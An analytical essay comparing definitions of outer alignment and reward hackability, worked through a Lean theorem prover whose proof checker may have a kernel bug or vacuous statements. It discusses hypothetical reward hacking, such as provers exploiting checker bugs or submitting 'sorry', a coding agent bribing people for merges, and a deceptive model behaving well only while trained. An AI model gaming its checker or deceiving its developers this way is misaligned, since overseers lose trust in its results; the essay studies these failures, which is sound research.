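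Assuming that the checker is sound would not help in the same way. The assumption changes nothing if the checker is sound, and it is false if the checker has a bug. The post's repair, by contrast, gives the optimal model more true information about its environment. An optimal prover with full information would know about the bug and use it on every false statement. A prover that wrongly believed the checker was sound would miss those points, so it would not be optimal.

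One could still stipulate that "the reward" means the ideal checker's reward. The clean set with a bug then passes, as in the last column of the table, but the failure the bug causes still has to be classified. When a predictor misbehaves despite a sound definition of the optimum, the post's explanation can be that training missed the optimum. That explanation doesn't fit a prover that exploits a bug, because the prover gets a perfect score on the reward actually used in training. Its failure would count as neither outer nor inner, so the developer would need a third category for faulty implementations. That category may well be sensible, but adding it means giving up Hubinger's claim that outer alignment and a model faithful to its training objective together give intent alignment.

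*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition that helps show what the stipulation hides. It calls two accounts of how an environment responds to actions exploitable if some pair of policies ranks one way under the first account and the opposite way under the second. Suppose the checker is sound in the first account and has a bug in the second. On the clean set, an honest prover that misses a single proof beats the exploiting prover under the first account and loses to it under the second. A developer who relied on the first account would be wrong about which prover the training favors. The paper also proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large.

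### A stricter relative: unhackable rewards

Hubinger's definition concerns only the best-scoring models, while Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward unhackable only if it never reverses the true reward's ranking of any two models.

They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. If the owner asks only for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable. If the owner asks only for the attic, a clean attic scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen on the proxy, but lower on the true reward. They conclude that a proxy may leave things out only if together they matter less than any single thing it includes.

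A reward can be outer aligned at optimum and still be hackable. Suppose a program gives 1 point for a proof and half a point for any file that compiles with a `sorry` in it. On the clean set without a bug, the best policies prove all 700 statements, so the reward is outer aligned at optimum. But a prover that submits `sorry` every time gets 350 points without proving anything, while one that proves 300 statements and never submits `sorry` gets only 300. Early in training, a prover might well learn to submit `sorry` instead of proofs.

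Only trivial pairs of rewards are unhackable over all stochastic policies. The proof by Skalse and colleagues relies on expected reward being linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. Each reward therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of these frequencies. If two rewards point in different directions, some small change in behavior raises one and lowers the other.

Training can raise the checker's reward while lowering the true reward, even when there is only one statement to prove. Suppose a prover submits an honest proof 50% of the time, an exploit 20% and nonsense 30%. Its expected reward from the buggy checker is 0.7, and its true expected reward is 0.5. If training shifts it to 40% honest proofs, 50% exploits and 10% nonsense, the checker's reward rises to 0.9 while the true reward falls to 0.4.

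Considering only very good provers doesn't help. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for the policies within any fixed distance of the best proxy score, however small. With the buggy checker, a prover that gives an honest proof 99% of the time and nonsense otherwise scores 0.99, while a prover that always exploits the bug scores 1. Exactly optimal policies all tie, so no reversal is possible among them. On the clean set with a bug, the reward still fails Hubinger's test because one of these tied policies is an exploiting prover.

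If neither the proxy nor the true reward is constant, and the proxy is unhackable over all stochastic policies, the two rank policies identically. They then have the same optimal policies, so the proxy passes Hubinger's test provided that the best policies under the true reward are aligned. In this sense unhackability is the stricter condition, except for a constant reward, which is unhackable but makes every policy optimal, including bad ones.

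### Finite sets of provers

Skalse and colleagues' theorem says that, for a finite set of policies, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. The theorem requires only that two of the policies differ in how often they take some action. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* says the theorem also needs the policies' action frequencies not to all lie on a single line.

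The case of two provers shows why the correction matters, since any two points lie on a line. If both rewards distinguish between the provers, they either agree on which is better and are equivalent, or disagree and are hackable.

For the three provers in the worked example, the checker's reward is a useful and unhackable proxy on the set with vacuous statements and no bug. The true reward, based on the theorems we had in mind, gives the intended and literal provers 700 each and the exploiting prover 0. The checker gives them 700, 800 and 0. It ranks the literal prover above the intended one, which the true reward ties, but it doesn't reverse the order of any pair.

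Adding a single prover can change this result. A fourth prover that proves all 100 vacuous statements but only 650 of the faithful ones would score 750 under the checker and 650 under the true reward. The intended prover scores 700 under both, so the checker would rank the fourth prover higher even though its true reward is lower.

A language model stores its weights with finite precision, so strictly speaking it can realize only a finite number of policies. The theorem therefore implies that some unhackable proxy exists for that set, but not that a checker's reward is one.

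Even a bug-free checker with faithful statements can strictly prefer a misaligned prover to a harmless one, rather than just scoring them equally as in the triviality objection. Skalse and colleagues conclude from their theorem that a reward for a narrow task can't avoid conflict with people's broader values, because the two rewards will invariably be hackable. If one prover proves 699 statements and leaves the machine alone, while another proves 700 and also hacks the operating system, even the ideal checker ranks the second one higher.

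They warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, and call their definition "arguably too strict". Hackability does not guarantee hacking, because training may never reach the policies that the proxy ranks wrongly. They suggest that later work should measure hackability in proportion to how likely training is to reach those policies.

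## The training-distribution definition: judge the reward only where it was used

Hubinger's test covers every input a model receives, both during and after training. Other researchers judge a reward only on the training distribution, which for a prover means the statements in its training set and how often the program draws each one. People often conflate two versions of this idea.

In what can be called the feedback test, a reward function fails only if it rewarded bad outputs during training. In the best-policy test, it passes only if some aligned policy gets more reward on the training distribution than every unaligned policy. The best-policy test therefore covers everything any model could have submitted for the training statements, rather than only what one model did submit. A checker with a bug that the model never exploited in training passes the feedback test but usually fails the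 best-policy test.

### Only the payments that were made

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) studies models that go wrong after training even though the feedback during training was correct. In one example, an agent in a simulated world has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, the agent learns to follow a partner bot that knows the order. When the researchers substitute a bot that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent follows that bot too and receives repeated penalties. The training program had rewarded only correct visits, so Shah and colleagues don't blame the reward.

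Under this definition, a failure is outer if the feedback on the actual training data was bad. If the feedback was good and the model still behaves badly in new situations, the failure is one of generalization, or inner. According to a footnote in the paper, the training data in many reinforcement learning methods are the situations, actions and rewards from which the program computes its updates. For a prover, these are the statements, submissions and verdicts that the run produced, so a kernel bug that no submission triggered is not part of the data.

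The paper also describes a hypothetical case similar to that of a proof checker. A company trains a model to write pull requests (proposed code changes), and programmers merge the good ones. The model comes to pursue clicks on the "merge" button. For a long time, the best way to get clicks is to write useful code, but later the model steals money and bribes people to click. Shah and colleagues treat this as goal misgeneralization. A prover might likewise learn to get submissions accepted rather than to prove theorems. If it submitted its first exploit after training, the reward would pass the feedback test. Hubinger would call the same case an outer failure, since he counts a security hole as part of the loss.

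The paper isn't entirely consistent about this. When it contrasts goal misgeneralization with faulty rewards, it describes faulty rewards as giving incorrect feedback, and adds in parentheses that their optimal behavior is undesirable. These two descriptions lead to different conclusions about the clean set with an undiscovered bug. Every reward given so far is correct, so the checker isn't faulty by the first description, but the prover that exploits the bug is optimal, so the checker is faulty by the second.

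In Framing 1 of *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Richard Ngo separates outer from inner failures by applying the original reward function to the model's behavior in a new environment. Competent but undesirable behavior is an outer failure if it gets a high reward there and an inner failure if it gets a low one. A prover that first exploits the bug after training still gets a 1 from the checker, so its failure is outer.

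Ngo worries that in very different environments there may be several reasonable ways to extend the original reward. This is hardly a problem for Lean, since anyone can run it on a new statement. But his Framing 1.5 also rests on a point that does apply to Lean. The model doesn't train in the new environment, so the reward it would get there cannot have caused its behavior. The causes are the rewards it got in training and its inductive biases, which are the tendencies of its architecture and training method to favor some ways of generalizing over others. Under Framing 1.5, a failure is outer if incorrect training rewards were the main cause. They were not the main cause of the late exploit, so it is an inner failure.

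If the reward runs on easily hacked hardware and the agent learns to hack it, Ngo puts the failure in a third category, tampering. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that one can instead see reward tampering as a kind of goal misgeneralization. Neither label clearly fits a kernel exploit, which arrives as an ordinary submission and need not alter anything on the machine.

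### Why an unpaid reward cannot shape a model

The best argument for the feedback test comes from the way training changes a model. In a typical method, the update after each batch is proportional to

Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π(pᵢ | sᵢ),

where pᵢ is the i-th submission, sᵢ is its statement, and Aᵢ is a score computed from the rewards in the batch. A positive Aᵢ makes the submission more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

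Suppose we run the same training twice with the same random choices, once with a buggy checker and once with the ideal checker. As long as no submission triggers the bug, both checkers return the same rewards. Every Aᵢ is then the same, so the two runs end with identical weights. The difference between the checkers therefore can't explain anything the model does afterwards.

This definition also helps the developer choose a fix. If the checker rewarded exploits during training, the developer can repair the kernel so that they earn no reward, then train again. If no submission ever triggered the bug, repairing it before training would have produced the same model, though the repair would still protect people who use the checker later. To get a different model, the developer has to change something else, such as the data. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters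 chased it, in episodes of 25 steps. When they tested it on longer episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this without changing the reward.

The causal argument is hard to fault as an explanation of why a finished model behaves as it does. It is less useful to a developer before training, because nobody knows yet which submissions the model will make.

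Correct verdicts on the training answers also don't guarantee that a model will cheat less. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a 2025 LessWrong post, describes an experiment on programming tasks that included incorrect tests. The researchers used a prompt that encouraged a model to cheat, removed every answer in which it did, and trained models on the remaining 146 answers without the prompt. GPT-4o cheated more after this training. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often cheated before, cheated less, but all the models cheated more than they did after training that kept the prompt. The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the answers. The model mentioned a test case in half of these reasoning traces and stated an intention to pass the tests in about a third.

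This was supervised training on a small set of selected answers, not reinforcement learning, and the researchers had not yet tried training on the answers without the reasoning. Still, the result suggests a problem for provers that reason before they write a proof. Suppose a prover writes a page of reasoning in search of a kernel bug, finds none and submits a valid proof. It gets a reward of 1, and the update may strengthen the search for bugs along with the proof. Whether the checker has rewarded a bad output depends on whether "output" means the proof or everything the prover wrote. If it includes the reasoning, the checker can fail the feedback test before it accepts any exploit.

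### The feedback test on the worked example

Here, "output" means the submission alone. On the clean set without a bug, the checker passes the feedback test. On the clean set with a bug, it passes until it first accepts an exploit. On the set with vacuous statements, the result depends on whether a valid proof of a vacuous statement is a bad output. If it is, the checker probably fails in the first few rounds, since even a weak prover can find some contradictory hypotheses. The checker may therefore fail the feedback test much sooner with bad statements than with a bad kernel.

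The moment at which a buggy checker fails is partly a matter of luck. Suppose that one submission in a million contains a working exploit. At the 8,192 verdicts per iteration of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 100 iterations produce 819,200 submissions. The chance that none of them is an exploit is about

(1 − 10⁻⁶)^819,200 ≈ 0.44.

Two developers could use the same checker, statements and starting model, and after 100 iterations only one of them might have an outer aligned reward.

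Does a single wrong payment matter? A common update rule takes each candidate's reward, subtracts the average for the same statement, and divides by the standard deviation. If k of 32 candidates succeed, each success gets a score of

A = √((32 − k) / k).

On one of the 200 false statements, a lone exploit among 31 failures gets an advantage of √31, or about 5.6. When half the candidates prove a statement, each proof gets an advantage of 1. Training therefore reinforces the first exploit on a false statement unusually strongly.

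On an easy faithful statement, the same exploit might appear alongside 31 genuine proofs. All 32 candidates then succeed, so every score is zero and the exploit is not reinforced. But the wrong verdict still has an effect, because a correct verdict of 0 would have given the exploit a score of −5.6 and made it much less likely.

A count of incorrect rewards misses these differences. Ngo proposes asking how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the misbehavior, which is closer to the causal argument. If correcting a few data points would have made a big difference, the failure is clearly outer. An early exploit on a false statement could well be such a case. One wrong verdict after millions of correct rewards would barely count if the model never built on it.

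### The best-policy test

In *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?*, alignment researcher Jacob Hilton treats outer alignment as a matter of data quality. He considers it solved if the training data correctly favor aligned behavior over unaligned behavior. In the comments, he gives a more precise version for reinforcement learning, the best-policy test.

This definition applies the "scores higher" test from the worked example to the training set. On a fixed set of statements, it gives the same result as requiring every optimal policy to be aligned, so Hilton's and Hubinger's definitions are closer than their wording suggests. A buggy checker fails wherever exploits score at least as high as honest proofs.

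Hilton's test differs from Hubinger's in the statements it covers. On the clean set without a bug, a developer can pass Hilton's test whatever mathematicians type in after training. But this holds only if "aligned" means aligned on the training set. If behavior elsewhere counts, almost every reward fails, because of ties like the one between the intended and literal provers. One commenter similarly objected that data don't determine how a model generalizes. Hilton replied that he had not meant to downplay robustness, which he regards as a separate problem.

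Another commenter objected that outer alignment is no more a data quality problem than a cosmic ray problem, since the right cosmic rays hitting a processor could also produce an aligned model. In his view, a real solution has to work with data that people can obtain. Hilton answered that even a scheme that is perfect on paper needs good data in practice. The objection has some merit for a prover, because using only faithful statements is a sufficient condition on the data if the checker has no bug, but it gives no method for finding the unfaithful ones.

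### Same checker, different statements

Changing only the statement set can change whether a checker passes either test. In the worked example, adding the vacuous statements alone changed the checker's result on the best-policy test from a pass to a fail, if the literal prover counts as unaligned.

Bugs can have this effect too. Suppose a kernel bug can be exploited only on statements that use one rare construction, and the clean set contains none. The reward then passes the best-policy test because no submission can exploit the bug. If 30 of the 700 statements are replaced with faithful ones that use the construction, the reward fails because exploits score as high as honest proofs on those 30. If the 30 new statements are false, exploits score higher than any honest submission.

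How often the program draws the 30 statements greatly affects the feedback test but not the best-policy test, as long as it can draw them at all. If they come up once in a million draws, most runs will end before anyone sees an exploit.

A commenter on a post by John Wentworth pointed out a problem with judging rewards only on the training distribution. In an experiment with simulated maps, the reward function might give +100 for stepping in lava while the training maps contain no lava. The reward does no harm in training, so it counts as outer aligned. If inner alignment means behaving well according to the reward, a model that later walks into lava is inner aligned too. The behavior is plainly bad, but it counts as a failure of neither outer nor inner alignment. The same would be true if a prover first exploited a kernel bug after training.

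The commenter proposed defining inner alignment as good behavior in deployment, regardless of what the reward function would reward there. The late exploit then counts as an inner alignment failure. Anyone who adopts the feedback test probably needs this change too, because otherwise the reward function could make no mistakes in training and the model could follow it faithfully, yet still be unsafe.

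### Wentworth's version, and Hubinger's reply

That comment appeared under the post *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, in which Wentworth draws the opposite conclusion about failures after training. He requires every system's performance in training to be a good proxy for its performance in deployment, so he counts it as an outer alignment failure when any system does well in training and badly in deployment.

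Wentworth's main example is evolution, which "trained" humans to reproduce in an ancestral environment without contraceptive pills. Wanting birth control didn't reduce reproduction then, but it does now. He therefore counts birth control as an outer alignment failure, because success in the ancestral environment is not aligned with success in the modern one.

Suppose training produces an unaligned policy. If that policy has the highest expected reward on the training distribution, the objective has an unaligned optimum and the failure is outer. If it doesn't, the training method failed to find the best policy. So when an objective is outer aligned in this sense, inner failures can come only from imperfect optimization.

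This requirement is hard for a prover to meet. A program that stores a valid proof of each of the 700 clean statements and prints nonsense for anything else gets full reward in training but does badly on new theorems, so even the clean set without a bug fails the requirement. The best-policy test can avoid this problem by judging alignment on the training set alone. Wentworth's definition doesn't allow that, because it includes performance in deployment.

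Ngo objected in the comments that no training environment matches deployment exactly, so in practice every problem would count as an outer alignment problem. Wentworth replied that they don't have to match if the architecture is robust to the changes that matter. This condition would exclude the program with the 700 stored proofs, but it makes the verdict depend on the architecture as well as the checker and the statements.

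Hubinger replied that Wentworth was judging a training process, while his own definition judges an objective. Suppose a deceptive model behaves well in training because it expects that bad behavior would lead its developers to change it, then misbehaves after release. Wentworth calls this an outer failure if the model is optimal in training. Hubinger calls it an inner failure because his definition assumes unlimited data, including data from deployment, where the model must at some point score below the best possible on the objective.

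They also disagreed about that limit. Wentworth pointed out that a model can't learn about one distribution from unlimited data drawn from another, and that frequencies matter when the input doesn't determine the answer. The same medical scan might come from a patient with cancer or from one without, so the best guess depends on how common each is. This matters less for proofs, because how often a formal statement appears doesn't affect whether the checker accepts a given proof of it.

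However, it can return even when the prover can flag bad translations. The same Lean statement might be a faithful translation of one theorem and a bad translation of another. A prover that sees only the Lean text cannot flag one and prove the other. The better choice for the intended theorems would depend on whether the faithful or the bad translation is more common, and that could differ between training and deployment.

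Wentworth later updated his post to accept that Hubinger and Ngo were using "outer alignment" in a way that excludes generalization. He wrote that, in those terms, outer alignment, full optimization and no generalization error together imply alignment. Still, the developer of a prover chooses both the checker and the statements to prove, and the statements probably change more often. Someone deciding whether to start a training run may care more about the whole process than about the objective alone.

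### Correlated proxies

The tests so far require deciding which policies are aligned. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) instead judge a reward relative to a reference policy, which they call the base policy. For a prover, this could be the model before reinforcement learning. They argue that designers choose a proxy reward because it seems to track the true reward under ordinary behavior. In a traffic simulation, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys as long as people drive normally.

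Their definition has two parts:

- The proxy must have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces.
- Such a proxy is hackable if some policy that is optimal for it gets a lower true reward than the base policy.

Average speed is a hackable reward in the traffic simulation. Controlled cars that maximize it block the on-ramps, so the motorway flows freely but the cars on the ramp never move.

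The true reward is 1 for a proof of the intended theorem and 0 otherwise, and the proxy is the implemented checker. Suppose the base prover never exploits a bug, and proves 60% of the faithful statements and 60% of any vacuous ones in the set.

On the clean set with a bug, the checker and the true reward agree on everything the base prover submits, so r = 1. But the exploiting prover, which is optimal for the checker, has a true reward of 0, compared with 0.6 for the base prover. The checker's reward is therefore hackable, because the definition requires only one bad optimal policy.

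With 100 vacuous statements and no bug, the base prover earns the checker's reward on 480 of 800 statements and the true reward on 420, and the correlation between the two rewards is about 0.86. Every optimal policy now proves all 700 faithful statements, so its true reward is 700/800, or 0.875, compared with 0.525 for the base prover. The checker's reward is not hackable, even if one thinks the literal prover should have flagged the vacuous statements. On the full set with a bug, the correlation is about 0.89, and the reward is hackable again because one optimal policy exploits the bug everywhere.

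| Case | Feedback test | Best-policy test | Correlated proxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean set, no bug | Passes | Passes | Not hackable |
| Clean set, bug | Passes until the checker accepts an exploit | Fails | Hackable |
| Vacuous statements, no bug | Depends on whether a vacuous proof is a bad output | Depends on whether the literal prover is aligned | Not hackable |
| Full set, bug | Fails once the checker accepts an exploit, or earlier if vacuous proofs are bad outputs | Fails | Hackable |

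*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that this definition is more lenient than the one from Skalse and colleagues. The earlier prover with 650 faithful and 100 vacuous proofs was enough to make the checker hackable in their sense. That prover doesn't count against the checker under this definition, because it isn't optimal and it still does better than the base prover. The 2025 paper restates the definition with a single optimal policy, which leaves the tie on the clean set unresolved. Laidlaw and colleagues resolve the tie by writing "for some" optimal policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the framework.

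The base policy sets the standard, but whether a proxy is hackable depends on the policy that maximizes it. So the checker is hackable on the clean set even if no trained prover ever finds the bug. In this respect the definition is closer to Hubinger's than to the feedback test.

Laidlaw and colleagues also show how a developer might avoid the bad optimum. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy, and maximize

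J(π, R̃) − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²).

Here R̃ is the proxy, σ is its standard deviation under the base policy, and χ² measures how much more often the new policy does things that the base policy rarely does. The proven lower bound on the change in true reward applies only if the new policy never does anything that has zero probability under the base policy.

A language model gives almost any text some small probability. Suppose that on each clean statement the base prover submits one particular exploit once in a million tries and an honest proof 60% of the time. Then λ is about 0.001. A prover that always submits that exploit has a √χ² of about 1,000, so its penalty is about 1 and its score falls from 1 to roughly 0. A prover that keeps only the base prover's honest proofs has a penalty below 0.001 and scores about 0.999, so in this simple case the penalty removes almost all of the incentive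 to exploit.

The penalty is harder to apply to real provers. The right λ depends on the correlation between the proxy and true rewards, which the developer usually doesn't know, so the researchers tried a range of values. The penalty also discourages brilliant proofs that the base prover would find once in a million tries, because they are as unusual as the exploit. This is a serious drawback when the aim is to prove theorems that the base prover can't.

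The method did well in the paper's experiments, none of which involved proofs. In a simulation of insulin dosing with a proxy that favored cheap treatment, the base policy's true reward was −72,600. Optimizing the proxy alone lowered it to −599,000, while optimizing the proxy with the best penalty raised it to −47,600.

### A verdict that changes as the model improves

Under the feedback test, a checker can be outer aligned in March and misaligned in June because the prover got better at finding bugs, even though nobody changed the checker or the statements. If outer alignment is supposed to be a property of the reward, this looks like a serious defect in the test.

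*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) argues that even after developers add a reward model and a monitor of the model's reasoning to a verifier, the desired behavior remains "metastable in the reward landscape". A metastable state survives small disturbances but not a large enough one. Honest proving on a set with false statements is similar. It lasts while the prover can't find the bug, and the feedback test returns a pass the whole time.

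Hilton explains that some errors in training data make models more misaligned as they become more powerful. His example is errors in judging answers that are too hard for humans to evaluate. A kernel bug is a software error rather than a human misjudgment, but it also becomes more dangerous as the prover gets stronger. If a weak prover never exploits such a bug, that is poor evidence that a strong one won't.

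Defenders can reply that the feedback test describes what a reward did in a particular run up to a particular time, and was never meant to certify a checker for all future models. Shah and colleagues use a moving cutoff like this for an agent that learns continuously while chopping trees. At each step, its training data are everything it has experienced so far. The agent learns to chop faster, which was always rewarded, and destroys the forest before it learns restraint. They count the destruction as misgeneralization because the earlier rewards had been correct.

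Under the same rule, a prover's first exploit is a failure of generalization, because the checker has not yet given a bad reward. Once the checker rewards that exploit, later ones may be outer failures. This distinction is odd, but it matches what the developer could have done. Withholding the reward for the first exploit would have helped against later ones, but there was no earlier reward whose correction would have helped against the first.

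Ngo also accepts a moving boundary, but his moves as people get better at assigning rewards. If developers learn to reward a model's internal activity as well as its behavior, more failures will count as failures to reward the right thing. He calls this a feature, because an outer failure is easier to see and fix. For models that keep learning after release, he suggests asking how quickly better feedback could have changed their goals. If a prover drops an exploit soon after the program stops rewarding it, the exploit was an outer failure in this sense.

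A developer can also check after training whether the feedback was correct, which is often difficult with human raters. Shah and colleagues could not decide whether InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chatbot model, showed goal misgeneralization when it gave advice on shoplifting, because they didn't know how the raters had scored such answers in training. With Lean, a developer can save every accepted proof and replay it through a repaired kernel when someone reports a bug. Any proof that the new kernel rejects may have been rewarded wrongly, although exploits of unreported bugs would still go unnoticed.

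The best-policy test avoids the objection if it covers every possible policy, because a better prover doesn't change which policies are possible. A buggy checker on the clean set fails the test from the start. But the developer can't learn this from a log, and to be sure that a checker passes, they would have to know that no submission on any training statement could exploit it.

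## The designer's-intent definition: compare the specification with the goal

A definition based on intent compares the rule that the designers chose for rewarding the model with the goal they had when they chose it. Applying it doesn't require knowing every submission that a checker might wrongly accept. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues wrote that outer alignment means "aligning the specified loss function with the intended goal". In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Hubinger described the goal as "the thing you're trying to get it to do".

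The definition doesn't mention any policy, and this changes some verdicts. The ideal checker failed Hubinger's later test on the full set because a prover could submit attempted exploits for the false statements without losing points. Under the 2019 definition it passes, provided the designers wanted to reward valid proofs and nothing else. The prover that proves every theorem and also hacks the operating system is a harder case, because one could say either that its designers asked for the right thing or that they asked for too little.

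### Ideal, design and revealed objectives

Some alignment researchers distinguish three objectives. The ideal objective is what the designers want. The design objective is their attempt to specify it, which they use to build the system. The revealed objective is the one that best describes what the finished system does. Outer misalignment is a difference between the ideal and design objectives, and inner misalignment is a difference between the design and revealed objectives.

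Suppose the designers wish for a valid proof of each statement in the clean set. If their design objective is the ideal checker, it matches the wish, and the reward is outer aligned even if the kernel has a bug, because the bug is an implementation error. If their design objective is the implemented checker, the same bug makes the reward misaligned, because the checker then rewards exploits that nobody wished for.

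The 2019 paper supports both readings. The phrase "specified loss function" suggests the rule the designers stated. But the base objective is the criterion training actually uses to select among models, and when the checker has a bug, that criterion is the buggy verdict. Hubinger and colleagues also explain that they chose the word "outer" because the problem is between the system and the humans outside it, and a kernel bug is a problem of that kind. The paper treats the stated rule and the working criterion as the same thing, which matters only when the code departs from the rule.

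If the design objective is read as the ideal checker, the three-part scheme calls the exploiting prover inner misaligned, because its revealed objective is to get submissions accepted and the design objective is to supply valid proofs. Yet the prover did exactly what training rewarded, and the obvious fix is to repair the checker. It seems better to add a fourth objective, the one the machine computes, between the design and revealed objectives. A kernel bug is then a difference between what the designers specified and what the machine computes.

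### Why a slip in the code might be a different kind of error

The best reason to judge the ideal checker, even though no machine runs it, is that outer alignment is meant to be about whether the designers asked for the right thing. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, illustrates a misspecified reward with King Midas, who tells a genie that he wants everything he touches to turn into gold and so loses his food, water and daughter. The genie did what Midas said, so the mistake was in the wish. If Midas had asked for a thousand gold coins and the genie had misheard him, he might have been just as badly off, but advice about choosing wishes wouldn't have helped him.

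Engineers distinguish verification, which compares the code with the design specification, from validation, which compares the specification with what people need. Verification should catch a kernel bug. Vacuous statements are a problem for validation, at least if the statement set counts as part of what the designers specified.

A developer also learns something different from each error. They can fix a kernel bug by installing the repaired version, without changing what they want, but if they learn that 100 of their statements are vacuous, they have to ask whether "prove these statements" was the right request. Separating the two errors also avoids an odd consequence of Hubinger's answer on security holes, under which a new release of Lean could make a reward outer aligned.

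However, a model in training never sees the designers' specification; it learns from the proof checker's verdicts. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, defines specification as the task of conveying to a machine learning system exactly what its designers want it to do. A designer who has the right rule in mind but codes it incorrectly has not conveyed it to the system.

The ideal-checker reading can also count too many rewards as outer aligned. Suppose a company rewards a chatbot for answers that human raters like, and the raters prefer flattering mistakes. The company could say that it specified accurate ratings and that the raters implemented them badly. If every fault counts as faulty implementation, the design objective is the same as the wish, and every reward is outer aligned. To prevent this, the design objective has to be something people can consult separately from the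 wish and the machine, such as a written rule.

### A scoring function or a physical process

davidad (2022), in *Reframing inner alignment*, offers another way to see the choice. He replaces outer alignment with "reward specification", the problem of finding a function that scores policies in such a way that the best or nearly best ones are desirable. A commenter applied this to a coding model like the one that Shah and colleagues imagined, which gets a reward when programmers merge its work, and found two candidates for the function:

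- The function is the judgment that programmers would reach under normal circumstances. It is well defined, but training evaluated it imperfectly because it never sampled abnormal circumstances.
- The function is the physical process in which people respond to the model's output and click "merge". Training optimized that function adequately, but it was the wrong function.

For a prover, the scoring function is either the rule "reward valid proofs", which a buggy kernel evaluates imperfectly, or the running of a particular program on a particular computer. The first option treats a kernel bug as measurement error, which understates the problem. Ordinary measurement noise averages out over many samples, whereas the same exploit scores 1 every time, and training makes it more common.

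The commenter preferred the physical process for the coding model because nobody had a well-defined function for judging code in bizarre situations. He thought davidad's split was useful only where the objective is a program and people agree on what it would do in new situations. Even with a proof checker, which seems to fit this description well, people who agree that the objective is "the program" can disagree about whether they mean the code or the rule the code is supposed to follow.

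### What the designers of a prover might want

Even with the design objective settled, the definition needs a goal to compare it with. At least three are plausible.

The designers may want true formal statements with proofs. *Construction-Verification* (2026), a benchmark for applied mathematics in Lean, says that a theorem must be true once its proof passes the type check, provided that Lean's logic is consistent. This guarantee also assumes that the kernel implements the logic correctly. With this goal, the ideal checker matches the designers' intention on any set of statements, however bad, because even a vacuous statement is a true formal statement with a real proof.

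This goal is sometimes exactly right, though it may sound too modest for anyone to hold. Provers often split a theorem into smaller formal goals with no corresponding informal theorem, and all anybody wants is a proof of each. Some of these goals have contradictory hypotheses on purpose, because a proof by contradiction assumes that the theorem is false and derives False from that assumption and known facts. Such steps are ordinary mathematics, so a checker should reward them.

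More ambitious designers want a proof of the informal theorem. Someone who translates competition problems into Lean presumably cares about the problems rather than their translations. Under this goal, vacuous statements make the reward misaligned even with a perfect kernel, because the ideal checker gives a reward of 1 to a proof that establishes nothing about the problem. Misformalized statements in general have the same effect, and they are common in samples of machine-translated statements.

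The designers may also want proofs that people can learn from. The ideal checker fails this goal even on the clean set, since it gives 7,000 lines of opaque steps the same reward as a short argument with a new idea. It also fails on vacuous statements. A mathematician could learn from the proof of such a statement that the hypotheses conflict, but only by reading it closely, and the checker's verdict doesn't indicate that anyone should.

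The table lists which checker matches each goal in the four cases of the worked example, leaving time limits aside.

| Case | True formal statement | Informal theorem | Proof people can learn from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean set, no bug | Both checkers | Both checkers | Neither |
| Clean set, bug | Ideal checker only | Ideal checker only | Neither |
| Vacuous statements, no bug | Both checkers | Neither | Neither |
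| Full set, bug | Ideal checker only | Neither | Neither |

Changing the goal affects more cells in the table than changing the checker does. So people who disagree about whether a proof checker is outer aligned may agree about kernel bugs but want different things from a prover.

Even within one training run, rewarding the same proof can match the designer's intention in one case and not in another. It matches if the formal statement being proved arose as a step inside a longer proof, but not if the statement came from a faulty translation of a textbook theorem.

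### Rewards for behavior that nobody wanted

Some researchers use a version of the definition that doesn't depend on finding the design objective. It applies to rewards that depend only on what a model outputs and not on what it is thinking, which *Reward Function Design*, a glossary of alignment terms, calls "behaviorist". A checker's verdict is a reward of this kind. The programmer hopes to end up with a model that tries to do X. If that hope fails, the reward may have gone wrong in two ways:

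- The model did the wrong thing and got rewarded anyway, or did the right thing and got punished. This is outer misalignment.
- The model did the right thing for the wrong reasons and got rewarded anyway, or did the wrong thing for the right reasons and got punished. This is inner misalignment.

When a checker rewards a kernel exploit in training, the failure is outer because the model was rewarded for something the programmer didn't want, whether the mistake was in the idea or in the C++ code. Rewarding a proof of a vacuous statement is also an outer failure if the programmer wanted a proof of the informal theorem. So is giving a 0 to a valid proof that ran past the time limit, if a missing reward counts as a punishment. When a prover searches for a bug, finds none and submits a valid proof, the failure is inner because the prover did the right thing for the wrong reason.

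The reason for placing the boundary here is practical. If the checker sometimes rewards unwanted submissions, another output-based reward would do better, such as the same checker with a repaired kernel. If it rewards only wanted submissions, no reward based on outputs alone could improve on it, because two provers with different motives can submit the same text. The developer would then have to change the training problems or look inside the model.

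Like the feedback test, this version depends partly on luck, and it counts an exploit that first appears after release as an inner failure. But it allows more mistakes. Its defenders say that a reward still represents the intention well if it is rarely given wrongly, but they don't say how rare these mistakes would have to be.

### Whether intent can fix a specification

The main objection to every version based on intent is that the intention may be too vague to settle disputed cases. A developer who says "I want it to prove theorems" has probably never considered whether the prover should prove a vacuous statement or flag it. Two people on the same team might answer differently, and either might change their mind after seeing an example. Until somebody decides, we can't use the definition to judge whether the reward is outer aligned in such cases, and they may decide only after the prover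 has exposed the problem.

Defenders of this definition can fairly reply that the simple cases are clear. Nobody who trains a prover wants it to prove that 2 = 5, and designers can intend to rule that out without having decided every other case. A definition could also reasonably leave the verdict open when the designers haven't decided what they want.

However, a developer can't really leave the question open for vacuous statements, because any way the training program handles a flag, including giving it no reward, amounts to an answer.

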